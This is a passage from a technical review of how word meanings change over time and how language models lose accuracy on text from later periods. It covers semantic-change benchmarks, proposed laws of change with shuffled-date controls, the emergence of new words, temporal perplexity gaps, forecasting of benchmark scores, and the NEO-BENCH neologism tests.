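Testing such measures requires words whose degree of change people have already judged. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) was the first shared test of this kind and drew 186 systems from 33 teams. Goworek and Dubossarsky used its four languages and three more, and scored each measure by how well it ranked the words by change, where 1 is a perfect rank correlation. With a model trained to compare word senses, a one-to-one version of their matching reached 0.69 on compressed vectors, and the all-pairs average reached 0.64 on full vectors. General multilingual models scored only about 0.35 to 0.40 on full vectors, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of measure.

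These scores come from short, curated lists of words. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues, which applied such systems to entire vocabularies and found that many of the top-scoring words reflected a change of topic or domain. Results from small archives are also less reliable. Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026), in *Dynamics of Meaning*, traced Sinhala from the 13th to the 20th century and found that a small set of unusual contexts produced a significant part of the measured change. Their dated archive has only 64,813 words, so a few odd sentences could easily dominate the results. They cite earlier work in which detection methods lost 67% of their performance on average when the archives shrank to about 150,000 words.

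### Two proposed laws and a control

If some kinds of word reliably change faster than others, a developer could identify the risky words before they change. Hamilton and colleagues proposed two such regularities. Under their "law of conformity", frequent words change more slowly. Under their "law of innovation", words with more senses change faster once frequency is held constant. They summarised both as

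$$\Delta(w) \propto f(w)^{\beta_f} \times d(w)^{\beta_d},$$

where $\Delta(w)$ is the cosine distance a word moves in a decade, $f(w)$ is its frequency and $d(w)$ measures how many senses it has. Across the archives, $\beta_f$ ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 and $\beta_d$ from 0.08 to 0.53. The researchers standardised the change scores before fitting, so the exponents show the direction and strength of each effect but not how many times faster a rare word changes.

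Counting a word's senses is difficult because dictionaries disagree, so the researchers instead measured how varied the words around it are. A word scores low if the words that occur near it also tend to occur near each other, as "mail" and "letter" do around "postage". The researchers acknowledge that this measure gives overly high scores to words like "also", which fit almost anywhere.

In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested whether the same laws of semantic change would appear in text where no meaning could have changed. They randomly shuffled five-word snippets of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 among the decades, so that every "decade" contained the same mix of old and new usage. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 with the real dates and −0.747 with the shuffled ones.

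The explanation is sampling noise. Let $x$ and $y$ be vectors of length 1 for the same word, from two independent samples of the same text. Their squared distance is $2 - 2\,x \cdot y$, which is twice their cosine distance, and its expected value is twice the summed variance of the vector's components. Therefore

$$E[\text{cosine distance}] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i).$$

The right-hand side is always above zero, so every word seems to change a little. It is also larger for rare words, whose vectors are based on fewer examples. If the variance falls in proportion to the number of examples, a word with 100 occurrences will show ten times as much spurious change as one with 1,000. According to Dubossarsky's thesis, *Semantic change at large* (2018), which reprints the paper, nobody had tested whether cosine distance measured semantic change accurately, although the vast majority of studies relied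 on it.

The team then measured how much of the variation in change scores each law explained. They used vectors of word-association scores, both in full and compressed to 300 numbers each.

| Vectors | Predictors | Real dates | Shuffled dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Compressed | Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Full | Frequency | 8% | 0% |
| Full | Frequency and number of senses | 9% | 4% |

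Only the difference between the last two columns, 5 to 11 percentage points, can reflect real change. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that a word's frequency probably plays a small part in semantic change, and that its number of senses contributes nothing independently because it is so closely tied to frequency.

Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They tested the laws with word2vec, which learns vectors by prediction, because compressed vectors make frequent words look artificially stable. They also started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for word2vec, but they tested it on independent samples from a single year, 1999, so their test doesn't fully show whether the problem remains when vectors are carried forward.

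Their own results for the full vectors also don't rule out the laws. With both predictors included, the effects had the predicted signs on the real dates (−0.69 for frequency and 0.49 for number of senses) and the opposite signs on the shuffled ones (0.53 and −0.52). Estimates for two strongly correlated predictors are unstable, so this is at most weak evidence for the laws.

### What later work adds

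The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* left open in 2018 whether such laws exist, and recent work has not settled the question. *The 6th International Workshop on Computational Approaches to Language Change (LChange'26)* (2026) accepted 14 papers, on subjects from Tibetan tones to therapy language on social media, and none of the titles mentions either law. Researchers do still follow the demand for controls. One of the workshop papers, on where new words arise, compares each new word with an established word of similar frequency, length and meaning.

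*ChronoLens* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast whole languages change, using 45 million documents in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. Most are parliamentary records, and the earliest date from 1803. The researchers passed sentences through four multilingual language models and trained another network to convert the models' internal activity into a list of features shared across languages and periods. They assigned these features to morphology (word forms), syntax, semantics or pragmatics (what speakers do with language, such as asking or hedging), and measured how far the average features moved from their starting point. This movement had a correlation of 0.72 with direct counts of linguistic change, compared with 0.29 for ordinary sentence vectors.

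Between 1950 and 2020, Turkish changed by 0.61, German by 0.43, English and Italian by 0.35 and Polish by 0.34. Differences between languages were larger than differences between the four levels. The Turkish figure is the least certain because the four models disagreed most about Turkish syntax and semantics. This may be because they split long Turkish words differently.

The pace was also uneven within languages. German changed markedly from about 1980, while English was furthest from its starting point in the 1990s and then moved partway back. A drift rate estimated from one language or decade could therefore be badly wrong for another. Pragmatics changed in nearly the same direction across the five languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and references to persons ("I", "you") became more common in all of them. For syntax the average was 0.00, so the direction of grammatical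 change in one language did not help predict the direction in another.

These findings all concern formal speech in parliaments, where procedure and politics shape the language, and slang could change quite differently. The study also averages over whole sentences, so it cannot show which individual words change fastest. Its main analysis does not test the two laws.

### Where new words appear

Forecasting new words would require identifying gaps in the vocabulary that speakers are about to fill. In *From sunblock to softblock*, the workshop paper with matched controls, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026) repeat and extend their 2020 test of two hypotheses about such gaps. According to the supply hypothesis, new words arise where existing words are sparse. According to the demand hypothesis, they arise among words whose use is growing, because people need new names as a subject grows.

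For published writing, the team looked for words that were much more frequent in American texts from 1990 to 2012 than in texts from 1800 to 1989. They matched 557 of these words with control words, for example "e-mail" with "message" and "sitcom" with "cinema". The new words had fewer neighbours than the controls, and the frequency of those neighbours had been growing faster, which supports both hypotheses.

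The team then collected about 260 million tweets from 2007 to 2021 and matched 231 new words. The supply result held again, but the evidence for demand was weaker. With word2vec vectors, neighbours of the new words grew faster than those of the controls on one of two measures. With vectors from RoBERTa, a language model that reads words in context, they seemed to grow more slowly. One reason may be that RoBERTa splits unusual spellings into fragments, so the nearest neighbours of "smol" were "smthin" and "smtimes" instead of words like "cute". Another may be that the earlier period on Twitter covers only four years, a short time for estimating a trend.

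These are differences between group averages, and the study reports no forecasting accuracy. Turning them into a forecast would be hard for two reasons. First, the team located each new word using text written after it had spread, then projected that location back into the earlier period. A forecaster would not have that later text and would have to search the whole space of possible meanings. Second, matched comparisons hide how rare new words are. Suppose a rule flags 60% of the places where new words will appear and 40% of the places where none will. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 60% of its warnings are right. If only one place in a hundred gets a new word, the share falls to

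$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.4} \approx 1.5\%.$$

How people form new words may be easier to anticipate. In published writing, 45% of the new words were compounds such as "laptop" and 29% added a prefix or suffix, as in "wellness". On Twitter these shares were 19% and 20%, and abbreviations, blends and playful spellings made up much of the rest. A developer could therefore expect many new words to combine familiar parts without knowing the specific words in advance, though this would help less with tweets than with books.

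Only 4% of the new words in either source were existing words with new senses. This probably understates how common such changes are, because the team selected words whose frequency had risen sharply. A common word like "sick" can gain a sense without becoming much more frequent.

Forecasting whether a word will survive is a different task from forecasting its emergence, because the word already exists and its early spread provides evidence. Ryskina and colleagues' review of earlier work lists models of persistence (Stewart and Eisenstein, 2018) and decline (Francis and colleagues, 2021), as well as models of emergence. A developer deciding whether to add this month's slang to a training set needs a forecast of persistence. To be useful, the forecast would have to beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that current growth will continue, on words coined after the forecasting model was fitted.

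### Predicting the new sense

Even if the two laws held in full, they would predict only how fast a word changes. Cosine distance measures how far a word's meaning has moved but not in which direction, so "awful" could have moved just as far by becoming a stronger form of praise. A forecast that a word is likely to change would still be somewhat useful, because a developer could monitor the word or choose a classifier that depends less on it, but they would need to know the new sense to label the new usage correctly.

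Linguists have long described types of change in word meaning, but the types come in opposite pairs. In Dubossarsky's thesis, for example, "awful" became more negative, while "knight" rose from a servant boy to a nobleman. "Bird" once meant only a young bird and widened, while "meat" once meant food in general and narrowed. He points out that linguists have mostly explained after the fact how a change came about, and have largely neglected the conditions that make a word change.

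Many new associations also come from events. The French study *Apprentissage de plongements de mots dynamiques avec régularisation de la dérive* (Montariol and Allauzen, 2019) tracks word use across two decades of newspapers. In it, "Katrina" starts close to other women's names. It moves towards "hurricane" in 1999, when a tropical storm first bore the name, and towards "disaster" and "flood" after the hurricane of 2005. Earlier trends in the use of the name could not have predicted these shifts.

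The same study offers limited evidence that some words keep changing in the same direction. In the standard version of its model, which penalises large jumps from one year to the next, most words moved steadily further from their starting points. Because the penalty itself favours steady movement, the researchers also ran the model without it, and the drift was noisier but still fairly directional. The direction disappeared in a version that tied each year's vector to the first year's instead of the previous year's. A steady trend might help a forecaster extrapolate a change already under way, but it wouldn't help predict one that hasn't started.

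### From measured change to model error

If developers could use a measure of semantic change to predict when a language model will make more mistakes, they could decide when to retrain it without labelling new text. Montariol and Allauzen provide a little evidence on this connection. They compared one fixed set of vectors for 20 years of the *New York Times* with vectors that could change from year to year, and tested both on held-out text from the same years. The average log-probability was −0.099 for the fixed vectors and −0.085 for the changing ones, where values closer to zero are better.

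Moving vectors helped only when training started from the fixed set. When trained from scratch, they scored −0.108, which was worse than ignoring dates. The researchers suspect this was because each year had too little text. The choice of window involves the same trade-off between bias and noise. The test articles were a random sample from the training years, so the result applies to fitting past change, not to handling later text.

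A correlation between measured change and model error would be hard to interpret. Rare words have noisier vectors, and models tend to predict them less well, so measured change and error could rise together even if no word had changed its meaning. Hamilton and colleagues recommend treating frequency as the default explanation for anything that correlates with semantic change. Unusual news could also raise both measured change and error.

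Shuffling the dates would show how much of the correlation remains when no change is possible. Even a correlation that passed this test would not show that new meanings caused the errors. To test that, researchers would have to vary the word and keep the rest of the sentence the same, as Zheng and colleagues did with their paired sentences.

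## How much models lose on text from other periods

The most direct way to measure how much linguistic change lowers a language model's performance is to train the model on text from one period and test it on text from another. A lower score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because text from the other period may just be harder. Studies use different baselines, which explains much of their disagreement about how much performance models lose.

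### Two training sets of equal size

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a model with 287 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for *Mind the Gap*. They trained one copy only on documents written before October 2017, and the control copy on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both copies predicted 1,000 other documents from each month of 2018 and 2019.

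| Text | Share of control's training documents from the test years | Control perplexity | Older copy's perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news archive | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Abstracts from arXiv | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

An increase of 6.3% means the older copy gave the actual next word about 6% less probability, as a geometric average over all words. The three increases do not show which kind of text changes fastest, because the control's advantage also depends on how much text it had from the test years.

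The gap widened from month to month. It also appeared in five different test periods and in German news, where perplexity rose by 15.2%. A larger model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity, but its disadvantage grew just as quickly. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on newer text did better than the larger model trained without it. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size today.

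Models' predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, but common nouns, which are far more frequent, contributed most to the overall trend. Performance fell faster on text about politics and sport than on text about lifestyle. Many of the difficult words were names in the news, such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi", so these figures reflect both linguistic and factual change.

### New words and updates to the weights

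The team also examined 287 emerging words in the WMT news. Each occurred at least 50 times in the test documents and was either absent from the older copy's training text or at least five times rarer there. Examples are "Novichok", the nerve agent, and "Ardern", New Zealand's new prime minister.

The researchers then tried a remedy called dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps learning as it reads the test documents in order of date. After document $D_t$, a program adjusts the model's weights $\theta_t$ to make that document more probable:

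$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(D_t; \theta_t).$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the document and $\alpha$ sets the step size. In practice, the program took several steps at a time and updated the weights more than once during a long document.

| Words scored | Perplexity with fixed weights | Perplexity with updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 22.5 | 22.2 |
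| Emerging words, all mentions | 109.7 | 66.3 |
| First mention in a document | 695.0 | 357.4 |
| Second mention, first still in memory | 76.0 | 44.2 |
| Second mention, first no longer in memory | 2,719.3 | 1,430.3 |

With fixed weights, the model gave an emerging word a probability of about 1 in 695 at its first mention. At the second mention, the probability rose to 1 in 76 if the first was still in the text the model could refer back to, because the model could copy the word. If the first mention was out of reach, the probability was only 1 in 2,719. This is lower than at the first mention, probably because such cases come only from very long articles. Current models can refer back much further, so this problem should now be rarer.

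The contrast between 110 and 22 overstates the effect of novelty, since the overall figure includes easy words like "the". A better baseline would be the control copy's perplexity on the same 287 words, which the paper does not report. Emerging words also explain only a small part of the overall loss. They had 87,636 mentions in roughly 13 million words of test text, or about 0.66%. Reducing their perplexity to the overall level would therefore lower the overall perplexity by only

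$$1 - \left(\frac{22.45}{109.73}\right)^{0.0066} \approx 1\%,$$

compared with the total increase of 6.3%. Most of the loss must come from words that were already familiar.

Updating the weights lowered perplexity by 40% on emerging words but by only about 1% overall. On arXiv abstracts, it lowered the older copy's perplexity from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38. But the control received no updates, so this comparison also includes the ordinary benefit of extra training on similar text. The gap to the control also grew more slowly on WMT news and on arXiv, which is better evidence of catching up. The method can also require few resources, since updating only 198,000 of the 287 million parameters worked about as well on WMT news as updating them all.

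This form of retrospective adaptation improved performance on new text but reduced it on documents from 2007 to 2017, with larger losses for earlier years. These older documents came from the model's original training data, so the model may have lost some memorised text as well as older usage. TiC-LM studies the same trade-off at web scale.

### Old labels and old pretraining text

Models for tasks such as classification usually train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of general text, and in fine-tuning, it learns a particular task from labelled examples. The data for either stage can be out of date.

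In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tested models on text from a different period than their training data and found larger drops in performance than earlier work had reported. They also found that further pretraining on text from the test period helped much less than fine-tuning on labelled data from that period.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, repeated the fine-tuning test on five of the same datasets and also varied the date of the pretraining text. They pretrained four models of 1.5 billion parameters, one each on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned every model separately on each year of labelled data and tested it on all the years. The table gives the average loss in performance for each year of mismatch.

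| Task | Fine-tuning data out of date | Pretraining text out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an article's publisher | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| Summarising news | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| Political affiliation in tweets | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Types of names in tweets | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Venues of AI papers | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mean | 2.84 | 0.41 |

On average, a year of mismatch in the labelled data reduced performance about seven times as much as a year of mismatch in the pretraining text. A developer with a limited budget should therefore usually collect new labels first. But pretraining mismatch can last much longer, because pretraining is expensive and developers repeat it less often. If the loss grows steadily, nine years of pretraining mismatch would produce a loss of about 3.7, which is more than the loss from one year of mismatch in the labelled data. Fine-tuning on labelled data from the right period did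 not remove the loss from pretraining mismatch.

Longpre and colleagues found that the newer of the four web collections had more unusual characters and scored lower on an automatic measure of text quality. The match between training and test periods still seems to matter, because the 2022 model did worse than earlier models on tests from the Obama years, whereas a general difference in quality would favour the same model in every test year.

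### Names, events and label balance

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, applied a control like Lazaridou and colleagues' to five labelled Twitter tasks. They fine-tuned ten models on older tweets and, for comparison, on equally large sets that mixed older tweets with tweets from the test period.

Training only on older tweets lowered the score by 4.5 points in hate speech detection, 2.4 points in finding names, and 1.7 points in deciding what a name refers to. It lowered the score by only 0.8 points in topic classification and raised it by 0.1 points in sentiment classification. The researchers suggest that the tasks with clear losses depend more on names and events, whereas the sentiment of a tweet is usually clear from its context.

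The hate speech result reflects very short-term change. The training tweets run up to 3 March 2015, and the test tweets cover only the next 11 days. Many are about contestants on the television show *My Kitchen Rules*. In 15 test cases, models trained without tweets from those days gave the wrong label in all 30 runs, while models trained with them gave the right label every time. The examples in the paper are insults aimed at a contestant called Kat. Models trained on other tweets about her had an advantage that has little to do with lasting changes in English.

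Hateful tweets were also less common in the older training set. When the researchers gave both training sets the same balance of labels, the average relative gain from training on tweets from the test period fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. Label shift therefore probably caused part of the original loss. The correction is imperfect because the researchers balanced the labels by discarding examples, which left less training data.

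Newer pretraining text did not clearly help. If it had, models whose pretraining text covered the test period should have gained less from fine-tuning on tweets from that period. They gained slightly less in finding names (3.5%, compared with 3.8% for the other models) but more in topic classification (2.0%, compared with 0.6%). The models also differ in size and source material, so this comparison is less controlled than Longpre and colleagues' test.

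### When a fixed model's score goes up

Agarwal and Nenkova found that a fixed model does not always get worse over time. They split four datasets into periods, fine-tuned a model on each period and tested it on all later periods. The scores below are RoBERTa's F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number out of 100. The old model learned from the first period and the new model from the second-to-last.

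| Task | Years covered | Old model, second period | Old model, last period | New model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Capital letters in news | 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Subject area of news articles | 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The old model's score rose on two tasks and fell on two. Averaged over all starting periods, news article classification was the only task with a statistically significant decline, and sentiment classification improved significantly. Yet in every row, the new model did better than the old one on the last period.

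Comparing the old model in the second period with the new model in the last shows how an up-to-date model's score changed. For product reviews, it rose by 9.0 points. The old model ended up 5.0 points behind the new one, so its own score rose by $9.0 - 5.0 = 4.0$ points. For news articles, an up-to-date model gained 2.4 points, but the old model ended up 8.4 points behind, so its score fell by 6.0 points. The old model did worse than the new one in both cases, but its score on reviews still rose because the later reviews were easier. The tweets of 2019 were also easier than those of 2018. Every RoBERTa model, whatever its training year, scored between 77 and 80 on the 2019 tweets but only about 68 or 69 on the 2018 ones.

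This removes much of the apparent conflict with Lazaridou and colleagues, who measured the distance from an up-to-date model. The tasks also differ, since perplexity counts every name and number, while a classifier can ignore words it does not need. Agarwal and Nenkova also excluded questions whose answers change, and Lazaridou and colleagues found a large effect on such questions. When they asked who held various government offices in 2019, accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier. But when they supplied a 2009 news article that contained the answer, models trained on data up to the end of 2008 and the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 out of 1.

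Pretraining seems to protect models from change. In Agarwal and Nenkova's tests on finding names in tweets, the score of a fixed network trained only on the labelled data fell by 6.6 points on average, whereas RoBERTa's rose by 3.2. However, RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps with all the test periods, so that text may already have included later usage. To check this, the researchers tested models built on two older sets of word vectors, using reviews from 2016 to 2018, which were newer than the vectors' pretraining text. Scores still rose over time, but this is weak reassurance because those reviews may have been easier. With GloVe, one of the two sets, a model fine-tuned on the oldest reviews scored 22 points lower than one fine-tuned on recent reviews.

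Studies also disagree about whether larger models are more sensitive to time. Agarwal and Nenkova found that larger models generally lost less and gained less from new labelled data, probably because they depend less on that data. Longpre and colleagues found that old pretraining text hurt their 1.5-billion-parameter model but had no clear effect on one with 20 million parameters. These findings could be consistent if larger models rely more on pretraining and less on fine-tuning. But Longpre and colleagues' larger model also lost slightly more on average from old fine-tuning data, so this explanation is incomplete.

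### Labelling new text with an old model

New labels are expensive, so Agarwal and Nenkova tried two ways to adapt a model without them. In self-labelling, they fine-tuned a model on old human labels, used it to label newer text, and then trained a second model on both sets. In the other method, they continued pretraining a model on newer unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it again on the old labels. The table shows the average gain for RoBERTa in F1 points.

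| Task | New human labels | Self-labelling | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Subject area of news articles | 5.8 | 1.0 | −1.3 |

Self-labelling helped on all three tasks and beat new human labels at finding names. That comparison favours self-labelling, because the model trained on self-labelled text also learned from the old human labels, while the other model learned only from the new ones. Combining old and new human labels worked better than self-labelling.

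Self-labelling may work well for names because the old model can recognise many new ones from the surrounding words. It is less suited to cases where the correct label has changed. If the old model treats "sick" as criticism, it will probably label "that drum solo was sick" as negative and pass this mistake on to the second model. The paper's tasks do not test this case directly.

### One model for each year of web text

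*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) studies how time affects pretraining text, test scores and the choice of models. It starts with three collections of web text, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but their makers filtered them differently.

In all three collections, documents grew longer and easier to compress. Their mix of subjects, mix of parts of speech and average vector all moved steadily away from those of 2013. Within a single collection, the average vector eventually moved about as far from its 2013 position as two of the collections were from each other that year.

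Some of this drift comes from how Common Crawl gathers pages. The sharpest change in subjects came in 2017, when the archive expanded its coverage and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Signs of machine-written text, such as the phrase "rich tapestry", rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the longer trends began well before then.

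To measure the effect on models, the researchers trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. Every model learned from 8.2 billion tokens and then predicted text from all the years, which produced a full evaluation matrix. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Subtracting the loss of the model trained on the test year corrects for how hard that year is to predict. The remaining excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test years. It was larger when models predicted text from after their training year than from before it. Longpre and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their labelled tasks.

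It is tempting to conclude that predicting the future is inherently harder, but the asymmetry has a simpler meaning. For an early year $e$ and a late year $l$, writing out both excess losses gives

$$\Delta L(e,l) - \Delta L(l,e) = [L(e,e) + L(e,l)] - [L(l,e) + L(l,l)].$$

The right-hand side is the early model's total loss on the two years minus the late model's, so the asymmetry means that the late model is better on the two years combined. One likely reason is that a crawl from 2022 still contains pages written in 2013. Later crawls may also be better training data because they cover more websites, which would have nothing to do with the direction of time.

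Either way, the cells above the diagonal measure a real loss on later text, since a model trained only on pages from 2013 has no later text in its training data. They do not show how much of that loss comes from new usage rather than new facts, new subjects or new websites.

### Text the models could have seen already

Thomas and colleagues also tested 13 existing open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 12 datasets with dated examples, such as patents, court cases and medical abstracts. They tested six of these again in a mode where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and counted those as separate models, for a total of 19.

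They also ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on two of the datasets. Both versions improved over time on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. Both declined over time on SCIDOCA, which uses papers from 2012 to 2025 to test how well a model matches citations to the works they refer to.

A decline on later text can show that a model struggles with unseen language only if the text was written after the model's data cutoff. The paper gives this cutoff for only one of the open model families, Gemma 3, whose training data ends in August 2024. The table shows how much of each dataset is newer than that, assuming that examples are spread evenly over each year.

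| Dataset | Period | Part newer than Gemma 3's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 1999–2019 | None |
| Court cases (CLERC) | 2006–2019 | None |
| News questions (StreamingQA) | 2007–2020 | None |
| Subjects of arXiv papers (WildTime) | 2007–2022 | None |
| Patents (USPTO) | 2006–2024 | About 2% |
| Medical abstracts (three PubMed datasets) | 2010–2025 | About 8% each |
| Citations (SCIDOCA) | 2012–2025 | About 10% |
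| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 2014–2025 | The last of 12 yearly sets |
| Severity of software flaws (NVD-VSP) | 2019–2025 | The last 16 of 84 months |
| Causes of software flaws (NVD-RCM) | 2017–2025 | The last 16 of 108 months |

Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 came out in 2024, so the examples from 2025 also postdate their training data. Their training cutoffs could be considerably earlier than their release dates, in which case more of the test data would postdate training. For Gemma 3, at least, most of the test text is old enough to have been in the training data.

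The results on that older text show that scores depend on the period, but not that models fail on future language. GPT-5.6's scores, for example, may vary for reasons other than linguistic change. StreamingQA ends more than five years before the model's release, so the model's rising scores on it cannot show how it handles unseen news. They may rise because the web contains more about recent events. On SCIDOCA, the model chooses from all the works cited in a paper, so the task would get harder if later papers cited more works.

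Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about an additional test with images. Two Gemma 3 models were better at spotting fake Reddit posts from the later years of a 2012 to 2019 sample, although all the posts were older than the models' cutoff.

### Forecasting the next score

Benchmarks usually pool examples from many years into one score. Thomas and colleagues compared how well this score and methods that take dates into account predict a model's performance in the next period. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

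| Forecast | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Average weighted towards recent scores | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest yearly score as the forecast cut the error by about a third compared with using the mean of all past scores. The forecasting model Chronos-2 was only slightly more accurate than the latest score. Extending a straight line through past scores reduced the error much less, which suggests that scores do not usually rise or fall at a constant rate. For monthly forecasts, the latest score did worse than the weighted average, probably because one month contains few examples, which makes its score noisy.

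The advantage of recent scores holds even when a model has not seen the test text. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems from 2023 to 2025, using the latest monthly score instead of the mean of past scores cut the error by 45%. The reduction was still 39% when researchers used only months after each model's cutoff. That restriction makes it a better test of performance on unseen material, but programming problems are weak evidence about changes in everyday language.

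Forecasts also affect which model a developer chooses. The most extreme case was in the WildTime dataset, where models assign arXiv papers to one of 172 subjects from their titles. Choosing by pooled score meant using Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 test years, but a Qwen3 model was better in 10 of them. Across all datasets, yearly forecasts that used dates roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available model.

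These choices are simulated, because neither the Llama nor the Qwen3 model existed in the years the titles came from. The example still shows that a large stock of old test questions can hide which model is better on newer ones.

A more accurate forecast of models' performance does not always lead to a better choice of model. With monthly data, the latest score predicted performance better than the pooled mean did but picked the best model less often. If one month's questions are hard for every model, all the scores fall together, and predicting that fall makes each forecast more accurate without changing the ranking. After Thomas and colleagues removed the errors that all models shared, the latest score's monthly advantage over the pooled mean shrank from 20% to 3%.

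### Recent or older training text

If a model's scores on recent text best predict its scores on the next year's text, training on recent text might also prepare it better for that year. To test this, Thomas and colleagues pretrained two models for each of several cutoff dates, one on all web text up to the cutoff and the other on only the last five years of it. They then measured both models' perplexity on text from the year after the cutoff.

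The model with only recent text usually did better on web pages and on medical abstracts from PubMed, but there was no clear difference on arXiv abstracts. A developer could choose between the two by testing both on the latest available year, a simple form of prospective adaptation that picked the better model for the following year in 97% of cases. Tests from five years earlier remained a reliable guide for the medical and arXiv abstracts, but for web pages they picked the better model only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

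The researchers also continued pretraining these models on small samples, each from a single year. For medical abstracts, the most recent year always gave the best results on the next year's text. For arXiv abstracts, it did so in only 12 of 18 cases.

All these tests score models on text from the following year, so they do not measure how much older usage a model loses when it trains mostly on recent text. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling data less often as it ages rather than discarding it, and they cite TiC-LM's evidence that replay, which mixes older data into each update, helps models retain what they learned.

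Their last experiment tested which examples developers should pay experts to label. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model to identify the type of error behind a software flaw from its description. With the same number of labelled examples, training on only the latest year instead of a sample from all past years raised accuracy on the next year's descriptions by 2.6 points on average, with a gain in all 20 combinations of year and budget. The test years run from 2022 to 2025, and the model came out in 2024, so at least the 2025 descriptions were new to it. The gain could come from new wording, new kinds of flaw or changes in how analysts assign the categories. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to ask analysts to relabel old descriptions by current standards.

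## Tests with new words and older meanings

Scores on dated text mix the effects of new words, new facts and new subjects. Tests built around single words separate these effects better, because a researcher can change one word and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Most of these tests use new words, but a few use meanings and spellings that people no longer use.

### Three kinds of new word

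Zheng and colleagues built NEO-BENCH from 2,505 English words and phrases, most of which spread between 2020 and 2023. They gathered candidates from Reddit, news articles and lists of rare words, used Google search trends to discard most of those that were not becoming more popular, and checked the rest by hand. The collection has three types of neologism:

- 1,092 lexical neologisms, which name new concepts ("long covid")
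- 1,196 morphological neologisms, which combine familiar parts ("doomscrolling")
- 217 semantic neologisms, which are old words with new senses ("ice" for petrol cars that occupy charging spots for electric ones)

The first of the benchmark's four tasks is translation from English into Chinese. Five leading systems of the time correctly translated only 34 to 47% of 100 sentences containing a neologism, but 67 to 73% after the researchers replaced the neologism with an ordinary word. One system translated "The environment cannot break down forever chemicals" as saying that the environment cannot always break down chemicals. Automatic quality scores often did not reflect such errors. Bing's translations ranked first of seven systems with human judges but fifth on COMET, a widely used automatic measure.

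In the cloze task, a model fills a gap in a passage from six options: the neologism, four wrong answers and a common word that also fits. In the definition task, it explains a word without context, and GPT-4 marks the answer against a reference. For the perplexity task, the researchers filled each gap in turn with the neologism, the common alternative and 5,000 frequent words, then ordered the words by the perplexity of the completed passage. On average, the neologism ranked 463rd and the common alternative 45th, although the original passages contained the neologism.

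The table gives the percentage of correct answers by type for three models from 2022 and 2023.

| Model and task | New concept | Familiar parts | Old word, new sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, cloze | 69.3 | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| GPT-3.5, definition | 81.7 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, cloze | 78.0 | 71.6 | 77.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, definition | 66.5 | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B, cloze | 69.6 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
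| Mistral 7B, definition | 66.1 | 62.8 | 49.4 |

These scores are now out of date, and even at the time GPT-4 defined 83.5% of the words correctly. The differences between types of word are more interesting. Llama 2 and Mistral did well on old words with new senses when they could choose from a list, but scored 29 and 21 points lower when they had to define them. Each task has only 87 questions about such words, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way.

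### Fragments and literal readings

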